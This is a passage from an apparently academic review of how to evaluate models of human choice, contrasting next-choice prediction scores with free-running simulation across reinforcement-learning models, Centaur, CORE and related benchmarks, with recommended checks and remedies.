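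Yoo and colleagues fitted six models with eight parameters each. All combined slow reinforcement learning with a fast but forgetful working memory, and they differed in which part similar pictures impaired. Likelihood and simulated learning curves favoured the same two models, one with slower reinforcement learning and one in which people confused the learned values of different pictures. They report simulating each participant with that participant's best-fitting parameters, which could describe either kind of simulation.

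The curves also showed that all six models did slightly better than people in the hardest condition, with six images of one thing, which the ranking could not show. A seventh model, which fitted every condition separately and had 21 parameters, matched people's behaviour in that condition more closely, so the simpler models were missing some part of the behaviour.

A second experiment, with 30 participants, added a surprise test without feedback. Yoo and colleagues fitted the two best models again, each with and without an interaction between memory and reinforcement learning. The four versions had almost equal likelihoods, and each had a 23–27% probability of being the most common in the population, but their simulations of the test differed clearly. Versions with the interaction did better for distinct pictures and for words, while versions without it did better for similar images. The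 likelihoods alone would not have shown that each version failed somewhere different.

In their card-sorting study, Steinke and colleagues compared the two models that learn about both rules and keys with one that learns only about rules and an older one based on attention. They scored all four on held-out participants, over about 63,000 responses. The total scores were further apart, but the differences per trial were tiny. The last column of the table shows which models reproduced people's reluctance to repeat a key that had just failed.

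| Model | Parameters | Log score, total | Nats per response | Reproduced the effect of the key |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rules and keys, with adjustable weighting | 8 | −37,412 | 0.594 | Yes |
| Rules and keys | 7 | −37,573 | 0.596 | Yes |
| Rules only | 4 | −37,713 | 0.599 | No |
| Attention | 4 | −40,269 | 0.639 | No |

The ranking and the check on behaviour agree. The rules-only model generates responses that show no effect of the key, even with the participants' recorded histories as input. But it is only 0.005 nats per response behind the best model, and a reader who saw only that figure might call the two equivalent.

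The group effect may not hold for every participant. The rules-only model had the best score for 26% of them, some of whom may not learn about keys at all. Steinke and colleagues also could not reliably recover the top-scoring model's parameters from data that the model had generated. For studies of differences between people, they recommend the seven-parameter version, which scored slightly worse but had parameters they could reliably recover.

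## Models trained on many experiments put to both tests

Each gambling-task model covers one kind of task, and researchers refit it to every new data set. Since 2025, psychologists have also trained single models on data from a hundred or more experiments. Such a model has far more data to learn from, but it can still predict choices well and simulate them badly.

### Centaur's lead in next-choice prediction

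Binz and colleagues built Centaur from Llama 3.1 70B, a language model from Meta. They left the original weights unchanged and added new ones, equal to 0.15% of the original total. They trained the new weights on transcripts of whole sessions, counting only the model's errors in predicting participants' choices. In each experiment, they trained on 90% of the participants and tested on the rest.

On the held-out participants, Centaur scored 0.44 nats per choice. Llama without the extra training scored 0.58, and a set of specialised cognitive models scored 0.56. The typical probability assigned to the choice a participant actually made was therefore 64% for Centaur, 56% for Llama and 57% for the specialised models. Centaur beat the specialised model in all but one experiment.

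Binz and colleagues gave each specialised model one set of parameter values for everybody. Researchers normally fit such models to each person separately, and Namazova and colleagues point out that sharing values puts the models at a disadvantage. Centaur also uses the same weights for everyone, but its input includes the earlier part of each session, so it can adjust to a person's habits. The two people in the earlier example have softmax β values of 1 and 9 and choose between options whose values differ by 0.4. Using one shared β for both makes predictions worse by an average of 0.12 nats per trial, about as much as Centaur's whole lead. Few real groups vary that much, but some of the lead probably comes from this difference in fitting.

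Centaur also predicted choices in experiments it had not trained on. In a gambling task with three slot machines, it scored 0.42 and the specialised model scored 0.98, where lower is better and guessing would score 1.10. However, the specialised model used parameter values from a task with two machines, so it was a weak baseline.

### Three simulations by Centaur's authors

Binz and colleagues then let Centaur run freely in three experiments, which they describe as "arguably" a much stronger test than prediction.

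One was the horizon task, in which a participant makes four instructed choices between two slot machines and then has either one free choice or six. People are more likely to try the machine they know less about when they have six free choices, because they will have time to use what they learn. Centaur earned 54.12 points on average and people earned 52.78, which were statistically equivalent within a margin of 3 points (P = 0.02). Centaur also explored uncertain options about as much as people did.

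A margin of 3 points is too wide for this task. In Hou's version, random choice earns 50.0 points. If the payoffs were the same, people beat random choice by only 2.8 points, so a model that chose at random would pass the equivalence test given enough sessions. Centaur's lead over random choice would be about one and a half times people's.

The two-step task was a better test because it examined differences between people. A participant picks one of two spaceships, each of which usually flies to its own planet but goes to the other one 30% of the time. On the planet, the participant picks an alien, who may hand over treasure. Some people repeat a first choice that led to treasure, which psychologists call model-free learning. Others use model-based learning, which takes the usual routes into account. If a rare flight led to treasure, they switch to the spaceship that normally goes to that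 planet. Centaur's runs, like the human sessions, included purely model-free learners, purely model-based learners and mixtures of the two. Binz and colleagues show this in a plot of the two distributions but don't report a numerical comparison alongside it.

In the third experiment, participants predicted the moves of either other people or an artificial agent in economic games. Centaur predicted people's moves correctly 64% of the time and the agent's moves 35% of the time. The participants also found the agent harder to predict, so Binz and colleagues count Centaur's failure to predict it as a human-like result.

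Da Pelo, Donvito and colleagues (2026) argue in *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* that human-like behaviour is not evidence that Centaur learns or plans as people do, because many different mechanisms can produce the same choices. They gave other language models a description of the two-step task's reward structure, without training them on the task, and had each make 300 decisions. They report that these models matched human choices about as well as Centaur. But they warn that the scores are not strictly comparable, because they estimated the other models' probabilities by repeated sampling, while Centaur's probabilities come directly from the model.

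The objection applies equally to next-choice scores and simulations. It matters to anyone who wants to use Centaur as a theory of the mind, but not to a researcher who only needs simulated participants that behave like real ones.

### Reversal learning, the horizon task and card sorting

Binz and colleagues suggest using Centaur for "in silico prototyping of experimental studies", which means trying out an experiment on simulated participants before recruiting real ones. This requires Centaur to run freely, and Namazova and colleagues tested whether it can.

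| Task | In Centaur's training data | Next-choice prediction | Free-running simulation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reversal learning | Yes, with several swaps per session | Better than Llama | Weaker reversal than Llama's |
| Horizon task | Yes | About equal to a learning model fitted to people | No effect of the number of choices left |
| Card sorting | No | Worse than a specialised model | Less accurate than people, with more errors of both kinds |

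The reversal task used the 100-trial layout of the worked example, with choices from a Q-learning model as the data. Centaur predicted these choices better than Llama did. But when each model ran freely 32 times, Llama's choices followed the swap more closely, while Centaur's reversed only weakly and varied widely between runs.

In the runs that never reversed, Centaur kept choosing the option that was better at first. The Q-learning model that generated the data would be very unlikely to produce such runs, because its settings never give an option more than a 92% chance of being chosen. Even at that maximum, it would repeat one option for 50 trials in a row less than 2% of the time. In other runs, Centaur's rate of choosing the initially better option varied between 40% and 60%, roughly as if it were choosing at random.

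This is the clearest published case of a large model doing well on one test and badly on the other, but it has weaknesses. No people took part, so Centaur had to predict and match an artificial learner. Centaur's developers count its inability to predict an artificial agent in their economic games as a success, and they could say the same here. That defence wouldn't cover the runs that never switched, because people do switch in such tasks. With 32 runs, the average choice rate on any single trial has a standard error of up to 9 percentage points. Namazova and colleagues also compared Centaur with the Instruct version of Llama, so some of the difference between the two models may come from that version's further training in following instructions.

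For the horizon task, Namazova and colleagues used data from 31 people. They fitted a Q-learning model to 25 of them and scored all the models on the other six. Centaur predicted the next choice about as well as the Q-learning model did. In free-running simulation, the number of choices left didn't affect Centaur's choices the way it affected people's. Centaur's share of good choices also didn't rise as much over the six free choices as that of people, who explore first and then settle on the better machine.

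Six people are too few to distinguish models with similar scores. Namazova and colleagues also made their own split of the participants, so Centaur's training data may have included some of the six, which would improve its next-choice score. Both problems affect the simulations less because the simulations used all 31 sessions.

Binz and colleagues had concluded that Centaur explores like people in the same task. Both results can be right because Binz and colleagues measured total reward and the overall strength of exploration, while Namazova and colleagues measured how choices changed with the number of trials left. A model that explores equally in short and long games could match people on the first two measures but not on the third.

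Hou's results suggest that the fault is already present in next-choice predictions. When people had seen one machine less than the other, they picked it on their first free choice 10 percentage points more often with six choices remaining than with one. Given the same human histories, eight models predicted changes of between −0.5 and 2.6 points. One of them was Minitaur, a smaller version of Centaur that Binz and colleagues built on an 8-billion-parameter Llama.

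The next-choice score hardly registers a missing effect of this size. Minitaur scored 0.409 overall and the Q-learning model 0.400, when guessing scores 0.693.

For card sorting, Namazova and colleagues used the 375 sessions that Steinke and colleagues had collected. They fitted a specialised four-parameter model, which learns which of the three sorting rules to attend to, to 80% of the participants and tested it on the other 75. The model beat Centaur on both tests. In free-running simulation, Centaur repeated a rule after negative feedback and abandoned a rule after positive feedback more often than people did. Centaur had not been trained on card sorting, so this result shows how well it transfers to a new task, which is the ability a researcher needs when prototyping an experiment.

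Binz and colleagues don't seem to have published a direct reply. Namazova and colleagues thank Marcel Binz for feedback on how to use and evaluate Centaur, so they are less likely to have made a basic mistake in running it.

Milena Rmus and Thomas Griffiths, who co-wrote the Centaur paper, later contributed to a more favourable test. In the comparison of people and agents by Rmus and colleagues, Centaur did the Iowa gambling task, a card-sorting task and an information-gathering task. The average gap between its behaviour and people's was 0.44 standard deviations, compared with 1.07 for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 1.36 for GPT-5 and 1.65 for Claude Sonnet 4.5. Training on human choices evidently brings a model closer to people than general training does. But the tasks lasted at most ten trials, so Centaur had little time to drift, and the comparison did not include a specialised cognitive model like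 the one that beat Centaur at card sorting.

### CORE and 67 published effects

Three tasks are a small sample, and whoever runs the test chooses them. In October 2026, Binz and Schulz, who also worked on Centaur, simulated dozens of experiments with a new model called CORE. They don't discuss the critique by Namazova and colleagues, but they agree with its main premise, since they call a good fit to human choices necessary but not sufficient.

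CORE has 452,608 parameters, while Centaur has about 70 billion. CORE reads a session's transcript as a string of phonemes, the sounds that make up words, and passes them through six layers of memory. Each layer predicts the incoming signal from its memory and stores the difference between the two, while older content fades. How much a layer stores and how fast older content fades depend on the context. Binz and Schulz chose these components because each has a long history in psychology.

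The training data came from Psych-201, a successor to Centaur's training set. *Post-training makes large language models less human-like* (2026) reports that Psych-201 has 25.9 million responses from 208,021 participants. Binz and Schulz used the 137 experiments in which people respond by pressing buttons, and held out 597,873 choices for testing. Dividing their total scores by this number gives 0.44 nats per choice for CORE, 0.55 for a standard neural network of the same layout and 0.65 for Centaur. CORE scored better than Centaur in 47 of 62 studies.

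The comparison with Centaur isn't quite fair because CORE had trained on other sessions from the same experiments, whereas Centaur had trained on the older collection and was given newly written transcripts. Oh and Gobet found that fine-tuned language models do much worse on experiments outside their training data. The neural network is a better comparison because it had the same training data as CORE. CORE beat it in all 62 studies.

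To test simulated behaviour, Binz and Schulz had AI agents write a simulator for each experiment and a script to test the main effects in the original paper. They dropped effects that depended on information the simulators couldn't produce, such as reaction times, and effects that the script did not find in the human data. This left 67 effects from 32 studies. CORE sampled each choice from its predicted probabilities and reproduced 50 of the 67 effects (75%).

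| Kind of experiment | Effects reproduced | Example of an effect that CORE missed |
|---|---|---|
| Exploration | 11 of 11 | – |
| Learning from reward | 10 of 11 | People learn better if they also see what the other option would have paid |
| Risky and delayed rewards | 9 of 13 | People prefer the option that wins more often when both are worth the same |
| Planning | 4 of 6 | More intuitive instructions lead people to plan more in the two-step task |
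| Learning functions and categories | 9 of 14 | People confuse two rules less if they practise them in separate blocks |
| Language and social judgement | 7 of 12 | People can spot ungrammatical sentences |

Some of the missed effects depend on knowledge from outside the experiment, such as how English works, which CORE had no way to learn. Others concern how performance changes with practice. In one condition, for example, CORE improved over trials but people did not. CORE also missed the usual sign of model-based planning in one of three two-step experiments, and Binz and Schulz note that it has no mechanism for planning.

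In six cases, CORE showed an effect in the right direction, but it was not significant. Resampled groups of real participants also missed some of these effects fairly often. Counting all six as successes would raise the total to 56 of 67, or 84%.

The 75% figure is encouraging, but it comes from an easier task than prototyping a new experiment. The simulated experiments come from the collection used to train CORE, so the model had already been trained on many people's behaviour in them. The criterion also covers only the direction and significance of an effect, so a simulated effect half as large as the human one could still count.

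Binz and Schulz also removed parts of CORE, retrained it and counted the effects again.

| Version | Next-choice score (nats per choice) | Effects reproduced |
|---|---|---|
| Full model | 0.439 | 50 of 67 |
| Without forgetting | 0.462 | 42 of 67 |
| One memory layer instead of six | 0.605 | 22 of 67 |

Here, the versions of CORE that predicted worse also simulated worse. With a single layer, CORE still reproduced simple preferences between options but lost most effects that require learning during the experiment. Without forgetting, it mainly lost effects that depend on the current trial, such as using the features of the gamble on offer.

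The three versions share a design and training data, so the two tests are more likely to agree on them than on models that work in different ways. Even so, the prediction score is a poor guide to how many effects a version loses. Removing forgetting worsened prediction by only 0.023 nats per choice, but the model then reproduced eight fewer effects. The one-layer version predicted choices better than Centaur did on the same data but reproduced only a third of the effects. Binz and Schulz don't give a count of effects for Centaur, so their article compares CORE with Centaur on prediction alone.

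### Playing well and playing like people

Many evaluations of AI models in psychological tasks report how well the model performs, which is different from how closely it behaves like people. People forget, get stuck and stop looking for information too early. A model that avoids these errors can therefore earn more than people do but simulate them less accurately.

Hou's benchmark, S1CogBench, allows a comparison of the two targets in three tasks. Its models include small ones designed to decide quickly, general language models and Minitaur. Hou ran both tests on each model and, in the simulations, measured its accuracy or reward when it played by itself.

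In the horizon task, the seven open models ranked in mostly the same order on predicting people's choices as on earning points. Nox, a small decision model, came first on both, and the rank correlation between prediction and reward was about 0.9. When Hou made every model sample its choices, the two rankings were identical.

Even here, the Q-learning model fitted to people had the best prediction score (0.400 against 0.408 for Nox, where lower is better) but earned less reward than Nox (54.6 points against 56.2). The difference in prediction is tiny and comes from the same six held-out participants as before. The difference in reward would be expected if the Q-learning model had picked up some of people's mistakes.

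In card sorting, the rankings diverged, and the winner also depended on the rule for turning probabilities into choices.

| Model | Next-choice score on people (nats) | Accuracy with each model's default rule | Accuracy taking the likeliest choice | Accuracy when sampling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minitaur | 1.344 | 28.2% | 34.3% | 27.1% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 1.431 | 31.4% | 32.4% | 31.0% |
| Nox | 1.552 | 32.1% | 32.1% | 28.7% |
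| Guessing | 1.386 | 25.0% | 25.0% | 25.0% |

Minitaur predicted people's choices best, but Nox was the most accurate player when each model used its default rule for choosing. Nox's default is to take the most likely choice, while Minitaur and Llama sample, so this comparison mixes differences between models with differences between rules. Minitaur was the most accurate player when all the models took the most likely choice, and Llama was the most accurate when they all sampled.

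Minitaur got its best result, but behaved least like people, when it always took the most likely choice. It repeated a wrong rule on 48% of all trials, compared with 7% for people, and gained accuracy by sticking to a rule until the task happened to return to it. Sampling its choices instead reduced these errors to 17%, the rate for random choice. A low rate of such errors is a sign of human-like behaviour only if accuracy is also high. People sorted 50% of cards correctly, and a specialised model fitted to other participants sorted 49%.

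The timing of rule changes in the simulation may have made the models look worse. In the original experiment, the rule changed only once a participant had found it. In Hou's simulation, it changed at the times recorded for each participant, whatever the model had done, so the rule could change before a slow-learning model had found it. This can't be the whole explanation, since the specialised model did well under the same schedule.

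The choice rule had an even stronger effect in a task with two options whose reward rates swapped several times. Minitaur picked the same option on all 800 trials, although the probability it gave to that option varied between 56% and 93%. Sampling from those probabilities would have produced dozens of switches, so some of this repetition came from always taking the most likely choice. That can't explain the runs in which Centaur never reversed, because Namazova and colleagues sampled every choice.

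In Mouselab, a planning task, participants pay for each value they uncover along several routes and then take a route. The models' rankings on predicting people's choices and on points earned in simulation were unrelated. The general language model Qwen earned the most of the open models, 17.40 points, by uncovering nearly everything, but it predicted people's choices much worse than guessing. Laya, a small decision model, was second at predicting people's choices but earned nothing because it stopped every game before uncovering any values.

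This is partly because the task changed. Hou's simulation made uncovering values free, so the best strategy was to look at everything, which people who had to pay would not do. Four of the seven models always stopped immediately. Stopping was always the first option listed, so they may have favoured whatever came first. The reward in this simulation is weak evidence about whether a model would search as people do.

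A model can also be highly accurate without showing the effect that a task was designed to produce. In another of Hou's tests, people learned which response went with each of several pictures. Their accuracy fell by 12.7 percentage points when the set grew from two pictures to six, because they forgot some of what they had learned. Given the same histories, Nox was right 86% of the time, compared with people's 80%, but its accuracy fell by only 4.8 points. An ideal observer that never forgets showed no drop, so a model that remembered the histories perfectly would score higher on accuracy but not show the effect.

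## When the two tests disagree, and which to use

Many of the models in the last two sections predicted people's choices well but simulated them badly. The cause can be a bug in the simulation, a poor parameter estimate or a process missing from the model. Researchers can tell these apart with checks, starting with the easiest.

### Finding the cause

The simplest check is to simulate sessions with known parameter values, fit the model to them and run both tests. Because the model generated these data, a signature that appears in one test should appear in the other. If it doesn't, the program has an error, such as starting the fitting and the simulation from different values.

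The same check shows whether the sessions are long enough to estimate the parameters. Wilson and Collins simulated 1,000 learners, each making 1,000 choices between two slot machines, then fitted the same learning model to each learner's choices. The fitted values agreed well with the true ones when the softmax β was between 1 and 10, and less well outside that range.

The next step is to plot the signature twice for the real participants, once from predictions on their recorded histories and once from free runs. If the signature is missing from both plots, the model fails on single choices, as Minitaur did in the horizon task. If it appears only in the predictions from recorded histories, the model was getting it from the participant's choices. Wang and colleagues used this comparison in the rock-paper-scissors study to separate language models that couldn't apply a player's rule from those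 that could apply it but had trouble continuing to do so.

The researcher can find where the signature disappears by lengthening the stretch that the model runs alone. The model starts from the real history at many points in the session and makes 1, 5 or 20 choices by itself, and the researcher records only the last one. For the worked example, the table shows how far the rate of choosing A falls between the trials well before the swap and those well after it. The person's own rate falls by 80 percentage points.

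| Model | 1 trial alone | 5 trials alone | 20 trials alone | Whole session alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repetition | 50 | 8 | 0 | 0 |
| Reward-following, fitted to a noisier group | 30 | 30 | 30 | 30 |
| Win-stay/lose-switch | 28 | 28 | 28 | 28 |
| Repetition, with separate rates after reward and no reward | 55 | 30 | 28 | 28 |

The repetition model loses most of its reversal within five trials, because each trial shrinks the influence of the person's last choice by more than a third. The reward-following model and win-stay/lose-switch reverse equally at every length, because their reversals come from the rewards. A decline spread over dozens of trials would instead suggest that small errors build up.

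A model can also go wrong because it reaches histories that the data never contained. The person in the worked example picks the worse option five times in a row in about one session in 1,000. The free-running repetition model picks it all five times in 22% of all five-trial stretches. With real data, the researcher can count how often the five choices and outcomes before a simulated trial appear nowhere in the real sessions. Real people also produce some histories that nobody else did, so this count needs to be compared with the same count for held-out participants. If the signature is missing even from simulated sessions that stay close to real ones, unfamiliar histories aren't the main problem.

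The last step is to add the process that the model seems to lack and run the checks again. Wilson and Collins discuss this for the reversal example of Palminteri, Wyart and Koechlin. They would discard the repetition model despite its better fit. But they take that fit as a warning that win-stay/lose-switch is missing something, and suggest combining elements of both models.

The model in the bottom row of the table is such a combination. It predicts the next choice better than either of the models it combines, and in a free run it reverses about as strongly as win-stay/lose-switch. But it is still wrong, because it stays on the worse option for 3.3 trials on average, while the person stays for 1.1. A sensible next candidate would base its choices on more than the last outcome. A researcher who revises a model after it fails also needs new data for the final test, because the revision may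 fit only the quirks of one sample.

### Remedies and their costs

If no parameter values produce the signature, only a different or richer model will help. The usual drawback of a richer model is that its extra parameters can't be estimated reliably from the data, as Steinke and colleagues found with their top-scoring card-sorting model. Sometimes, though, an extra parameter makes the others easier to estimate. Wilson and Collins simulated learners with a bias towards the left-hand option, then fitted the learning model with and without a parameter for the bias. Including it gave much more accurate estimates of the learning rate and β, because the model no longer treated the bias as noise.

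If the model can produce the signature, but not with its fitted values, researchers can change how they fit it. For example, they can fit several steps at a time, so that an early mistake also raises the loss on later steps. Ye, Huang and colleagues (2026) did this in *A Probabilistic Lateral Motion Prediction Model with Improved Response Fidelity*, for a model of a car's sideways movement with 100 steps per second. In training, the model ran on its own predictions for 1 to 100 steps. They then let it run alone through six test manoeuvres of four to five seconds.

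As the training stretch grew from 1 step to 100, the average error in sideways velocity fell from 0.25 to 0.04 metres per second, and the error in position fell from 0.93 to 0.48 metres. The velocity error changed little between 50 steps and 100. Without a direct penalty on the accumulated velocity error, the velocity error at 100 steps was 0.13 metres per second instead of 0.04.

Ye and colleagues also tried a simpler remedy on two rival models. From the versions of each model saved during training, they picked one by its error over 100 steps of free-running simulation instead of its error over a single step. With no extra training, one model's position error fell from 1.07 to 0.60 metres. The other's fell from 1.05 to 0.80 metres, but its velocity error got slightly worse.

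When fitting a model of human choices over several steps, researchers should score the probability the model gives to the real choice several trials ahead. Distance from the recorded path is a fair measure of error for a car, which follows nearly the same path when it receives the same steering twice, but human sessions vary too much for that measure.

Fitting a model over several steps isn't always necessary. *Unveiling Uniform Shifted Power Law in Stochastic Human and Autonomous Driving Behavior* (2025) compares predicting driving behaviour 0.8 seconds ahead in one step with predicting it in four, each starting from the previous prediction. The two methods gave similar distributions, including the rare extremes. But four steps is a very short run compared with a session of 100 trials, so the result may not hold for longer simulations.

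Researchers can also fit a model by choosing parameter values that make statistics of its simulated sessions match the person's. Those statistics then no longer test the model, and its other predictions may suffer. In the worked example, raising the parameter of win-stay/lose-switch from its best-fitting value to 0.95 increases its free-running rate of choosing the better option from 64% to 77%, closer to the person's 90%. But its next-choice score worsens from 0.578 to 0.83, which is worse than coin-flipping. A conflict this large suggests that the model is misspecified, because with enough data both ways of fitting a correct model lead to the same parameter values.

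A third kind of remedy trains the model on histories it produced itself. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell proposed DAgger, short for dataset aggregation. The engineer runs the model, asks the expert what they would have done in each situation the model reached, adds the answers to the training data, refits the model and repeats.

Participants can't answer such questions, but an experimenter could instruct new participants to make the model's choices and then let them choose freely. The horizon task uses the same method of instructing participants' first four choices before letting them choose. Each round of testing would need new participants, and people may learn differently from instructed choices than from their own.

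Scheduled sampling, a technique from text generation, needs no new data. During training, it replaces some of the real past items with the model's own samples, usually more of them as training goes on. The target is still what the participant did next, so the model learns to predict that choice from a history the participant never had.

If a researcher trained the repetition model entirely on its own past choices, the best repeat rate would be 0.5, because those choices have no connection with the person's. The model would then choose at random, even if the participant had a real habit of repeating choices.

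Training a model to run on its own doesn't always help either. In *Do Better Imagined Rollouts Mean Better Robot Control?*, Raghavan and Singh (2026) simulated a robot that estimates its position from wheel readings and occasional sightings of landmarks, and steers by that estimate. They retrained three of the learned estimators on recordings with longer gaps between sightings.

When the robot faced several sensing problems at once, two of the three followed the path more closely, and the better one's average error fell from 1.72 to 1.06 metres. When the only problem was a gap in the sightings, the other of the two did worse than before at every gap length. The third did not improve consistently in either test.

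### Choosing a test for a purpose

| Purpose | Test that should decide | Whose history the model receives |
|---|---|---|
| Estimating a person's hidden values trial by trial | Next-choice prediction, once the model has reproduced the signature in a free run | The participant's |
| Forecasting the next action | Next-choice prediction on new people or later dates | The real one, as far as it will be available in use |
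| Replacing participants | Free-running simulation, including tasks outside the training data | The model's own |
| Explaining a mechanism | Both tests, and prediction of a new condition | Each in turn |

Hidden values estimated from a participant's real history, such as how much the person valued an option on trial 30, are meaningful only if the model is roughly right. Wilson and Collins therefore advise researchers to extract them only from the winning model, and only once they are satisfied that it captures the behaviour. This also removes the temptation to try several models until one matches the brain data.

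A forecaster who always has the latest record doesn't need free-running simulation. If the record arrives late, for instance once a week, the forecaster needs a score for predictions a week ahead.

A model that simulates a participant has no real person's choices to correct it, so only a free run, like those that Namazova and colleagues gave Centaur, tests it the way it will be used. A researcher who wants to use the model to try out new experiments should also test it on tasks it hasn't trained on.

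Some studies don't need to choose between models. Palminteri and colleagues give the example of a researcher who fits a well-documented model to see how its parameters vary between people or conditions. They ask researchers doing this to state in the analysis plan that they are using the model as a measuring tool and not testing it as a hypothesis.

### A six-step design

For studies that do use models as hypotheses about the mind, Palminteri and colleagues recommend six steps:

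1. Design a task that should produce at least one behavioural effect on which the competing models differ.
2. Simulate the models over a wide range of parameters to confirm that they behave differently, and check that the model comparison picks the right model when the data come from a known one. If either check fails, change the task or the models.
3. Run the experiment.
4. Check that the effect is present in the data.
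5. Fit the models and compare them, preferably on data held out from the fitting.
6. Simulate the models with their best-fitting parameters. The best-fitting model should reproduce the effect, and ideally its rivals should not.

Studies that set out to explain a known effect start at step 4, because the data already exist. In the other kind of study, the models come first and researchers may not know which effect to look for. Palminteri and colleagues give the example of whether people learn more from good news than from bad, a bias that might have only a small influence on average behaviour. In such cases, they accept good recovery of known models and better prediction of held-out data as enough.

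Wilson and Collins are stricter. They write that there is almost no point in fitting a model when simple analyses of the behaviour show no sign of the process being modelled. This is a good default for a new task, where a missing effect often means that the task didn't work. But it would rule out some reasonable studies of small biases, which can rely on the recovery checks instead.

The six steps don't include a rule for a model that predicts choices best at step 5 but fails to produce the effect at step 6, as the repetition model does. If the study is about the effect, the failure should count for more than the better prediction, because a model that can't produce the effect can't explain it. The rival that does produce it still needs work if it predicts choices worse.

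### Fitting in one condition and predicting another

Busemeyer and Wang (2000), in *Model Comparisons and Model Selections Based on Generalization Criterion Methodology*, describe another way to choose between models. Cross-validation scores a model on held-out data from the same experimental design. With very large samples, the held-out data are almost identical to the rest, so cross-validation adds little to the original fit and tends to favour the most complex model. The generalisation criterion instead uses two different designs:

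1. Split the conditions into a calibration set and a generalisation set on which the models should differ.
2. Fit each model to the calibration set.
3. Check that the parameter estimates are precise.
4. Keep the parameters fixed, compute each model's predictions for the generalisation set, and check that the predictions really differ.
5. Measure how far each model's predictions are from the data.
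6. Choose the model with the smallest error.

Busemeyer and Wang tested the method on simulated choices between two gambles, with 2,000 choices in each of 29 conditions. In the process that generated the data, the difference in value between the gambles has less effect on choices when their payoffs vary widely. Two of the three candidate models leave out this effect of variance, and the third includes it but wrongly assumes that the value of money increases linearly with the amount. They fitted the models to 17 conditions with small and medium payoffs and predicted 12 conditions with large ones. The table gives each model's misfit relative to the true process, and lower is better. The two columns use slightly different measures, so only comparisons within a column are meaningful.

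| Model | Includes the effect of variance | Misfit in the 17 calibration conditions | Misfit in the 12 new conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| One parameter | No | 841 | 6,420 |
| Six parameters | No | 45 | 74,216 |
| Two parameters | Yes | 177 | 272 |

The six-parameter model fit the calibration conditions best but predicted the new ones by far the worst. Its extra parameters made up for the missing principle within the range of the data, but not outside it.

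The method can reveal the flaw in a model like the repetition model without simulation, if the new condition is well chosen. If the swap in the worked example moved to trial 30, the repetition model would score about the same. If the better option changed every ten trials, its score would worsen from 0.481 to 0.557, while the reward-following model's would stay at 0.493, so the ranking would reverse.

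The generalisation criterion assumes that a person's parameters stay the same in both conditions, but they may not. People may learn faster when the task changes more often, and a model with a fixed learning rate would then fail even if its learning rule were right. Robinson, Adelman and Yu (2026), in *Flexibility and misspecification in invariance testing*, argue that predicting a new condition can be a stronger test than fitting one set of parameters to all conditions together, because it is sensitive to misspecification as well as to changes in the parameters. A failed prediction therefore doesn't show whether the model is misspecified or the parameters changed.

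Busemeyer and Wang let researchers estimate a few new parameters in the second condition, as long as every model gets the same number. They also let researchers fit a model to one kind of data and predict another, such as fitting choices and predicting how long people take to choose.

### Who decides which effects count

A next-choice score uses every trial, but a comparison of simulated sessions depends on which effects the researcher selects. Two psychologists disagreed about whether this kind of selection is a weakness.

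Navarro (2019) argues in *Between the devil and the deep blue sea* that every psychological model is wrong in some systematic way, so a statistical score can favour a model for reasons that don't matter to the scientific question. In an example from Navarro's earlier work with Michael Lee, people rated the similarity of nine items that combined three shapes with three colours. The best statistical summary placed the items in a four-dimensional space.

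Models that used this space failed badly when people had to sort the same items into categories. People were attending to features such as "circle or not a circle", which took six dimensions to represent. The statistical method had correctly solved the problem it was designed for, but its solution didn't work for categorization.

Navarro values theories that lead researchers to effects they hadn't looked for, as Rescorla and Wagner's learning rule did. Navarro thinks understanding how a model produces a pattern is often more useful than measuring the model's overall fit.

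Evans (2020), in *What factors are most important in finding the best model*, replies that no part of the data is inherently more important than the rest. Any one plot shows some patterns and hides others, and researchers have no agreed way to weigh the patterns when different models fit different ones best. Quantitative methods use all the data and give the same answer to everyone who applies them.

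Evans also objects to dismissing some of a model's assumptions as minor. A researcher can then credit every success to the core of the theory and blame every failure on the details, which makes the theory impossible to reject.

The reply includes a case in which selected effects misled researchers. People judged which way a cloud of dots was moving while the evidence changed during each trial, and researchers compared two models of their choices and response times. In the urgency-gating model, people rely mainly on recent evidence and become more willing to decide as time passes. In the diffusion model, they add up evidence until it reaches a threshold. Both models appeared to fit two popular summary plots well, with urgency gating slightly ahead. However, the diffusion model clearly fit the full distributions of response times better, and most earlier studies had used only the summaries.

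The case is a good argument against judging models by one or two plots, but a weaker one for using next-choice scores in learning tasks. Comparing full distributions also tests a model's output against people's behaviour, so a thorough simulation study would include it. In the dot task, the models explain each trial separately, so it makes little difference whose earlier choices they are given. In a learning task, a score based on real histories can favour a model that depends on them, and using more of the same data doesn't remove this bias.

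Researchers can take the effects they test from earlier work, which leaves them less freedom to pick ones that favour a model. *Validated Behavioral Hypotheses as a Lens for Evaluating Participant Simulation* (2026) scores simulated participants on 45 hypotheses from 12 studies, all of which have some support from follow-up research. By default, the simulations use the same number of participants per condition as the original studies. A list of hypotheses chosen this way can still omit something important about how people behave.

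### Mechanism and noise

A match between simulated and real sessions doesn't show that the model works the way people do, an objection Da Pelo and colleagues raised about Centaur. Palminteri and colleagues point out that a formula for a smooth learning curve can follow directly from the delta rule. The formula and the rule then produce the same curve, although only the rule describes a process.

Changing the conditions can separate models that look alike in one task. *Measuring Human Behavior Through Controlled Perturbations* (2026) proposes counting a model as equivalent to a person only if it responds the same way to interventions that were not used to fit it. For example, an experimenter could stop all rewards for ten trials and check whether the model and the participants react alike. The test is stronger when the interventions are more varied.

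Simulation is also noisier than a next-choice score. Running more simulated sessions removes the noise from the simulation, but not the noise in the human data. For 28 people like the idealised person, the average rate of choosing A before the swap would have a standard error of 0.8 percentage points, and only recruiting more people would reduce that. When an effect is small compared with this error, a next-choice score is better because it can pick up a small advantage on every trial.

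### When replaying the record gave the better ranking

In their main experiment, Raghavan and Singh asked which offline test best predicts how well an estimator will steer the robot. They compared six estimators under 24 sensing conditions. One test replayed a recorded drive, including the landmark sightings. Another withheld the sightings and ran the estimator for 20 steps, or two seconds, on the wheel readings alone. The replay test's ranking of the estimators was closer to their ranking by actual steering performance, with a rank correlation of 0.92, against 0.77 for the test without sightings.

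They then repeated the comparison with a different controller and added a test in which the estimator drove its own simulated run. Its estimate determined the next steering command, which determined the next position, and no sightings corrected the estimate.

| Test | Rank correlation with steering performance | Conditions in which it picked the wrong best estimator |
|---|---|---|
| Replay of the recorded drive | 0.85 | 18 of 24 |
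| 20 steps with a correction every 5 | 0.80 | 17 of 24 |
| 20 steps with no corrections | 0.80 | 15 of 24 |
| 20 steps driven by the estimator itself | 0.74 | 20 of 24 |

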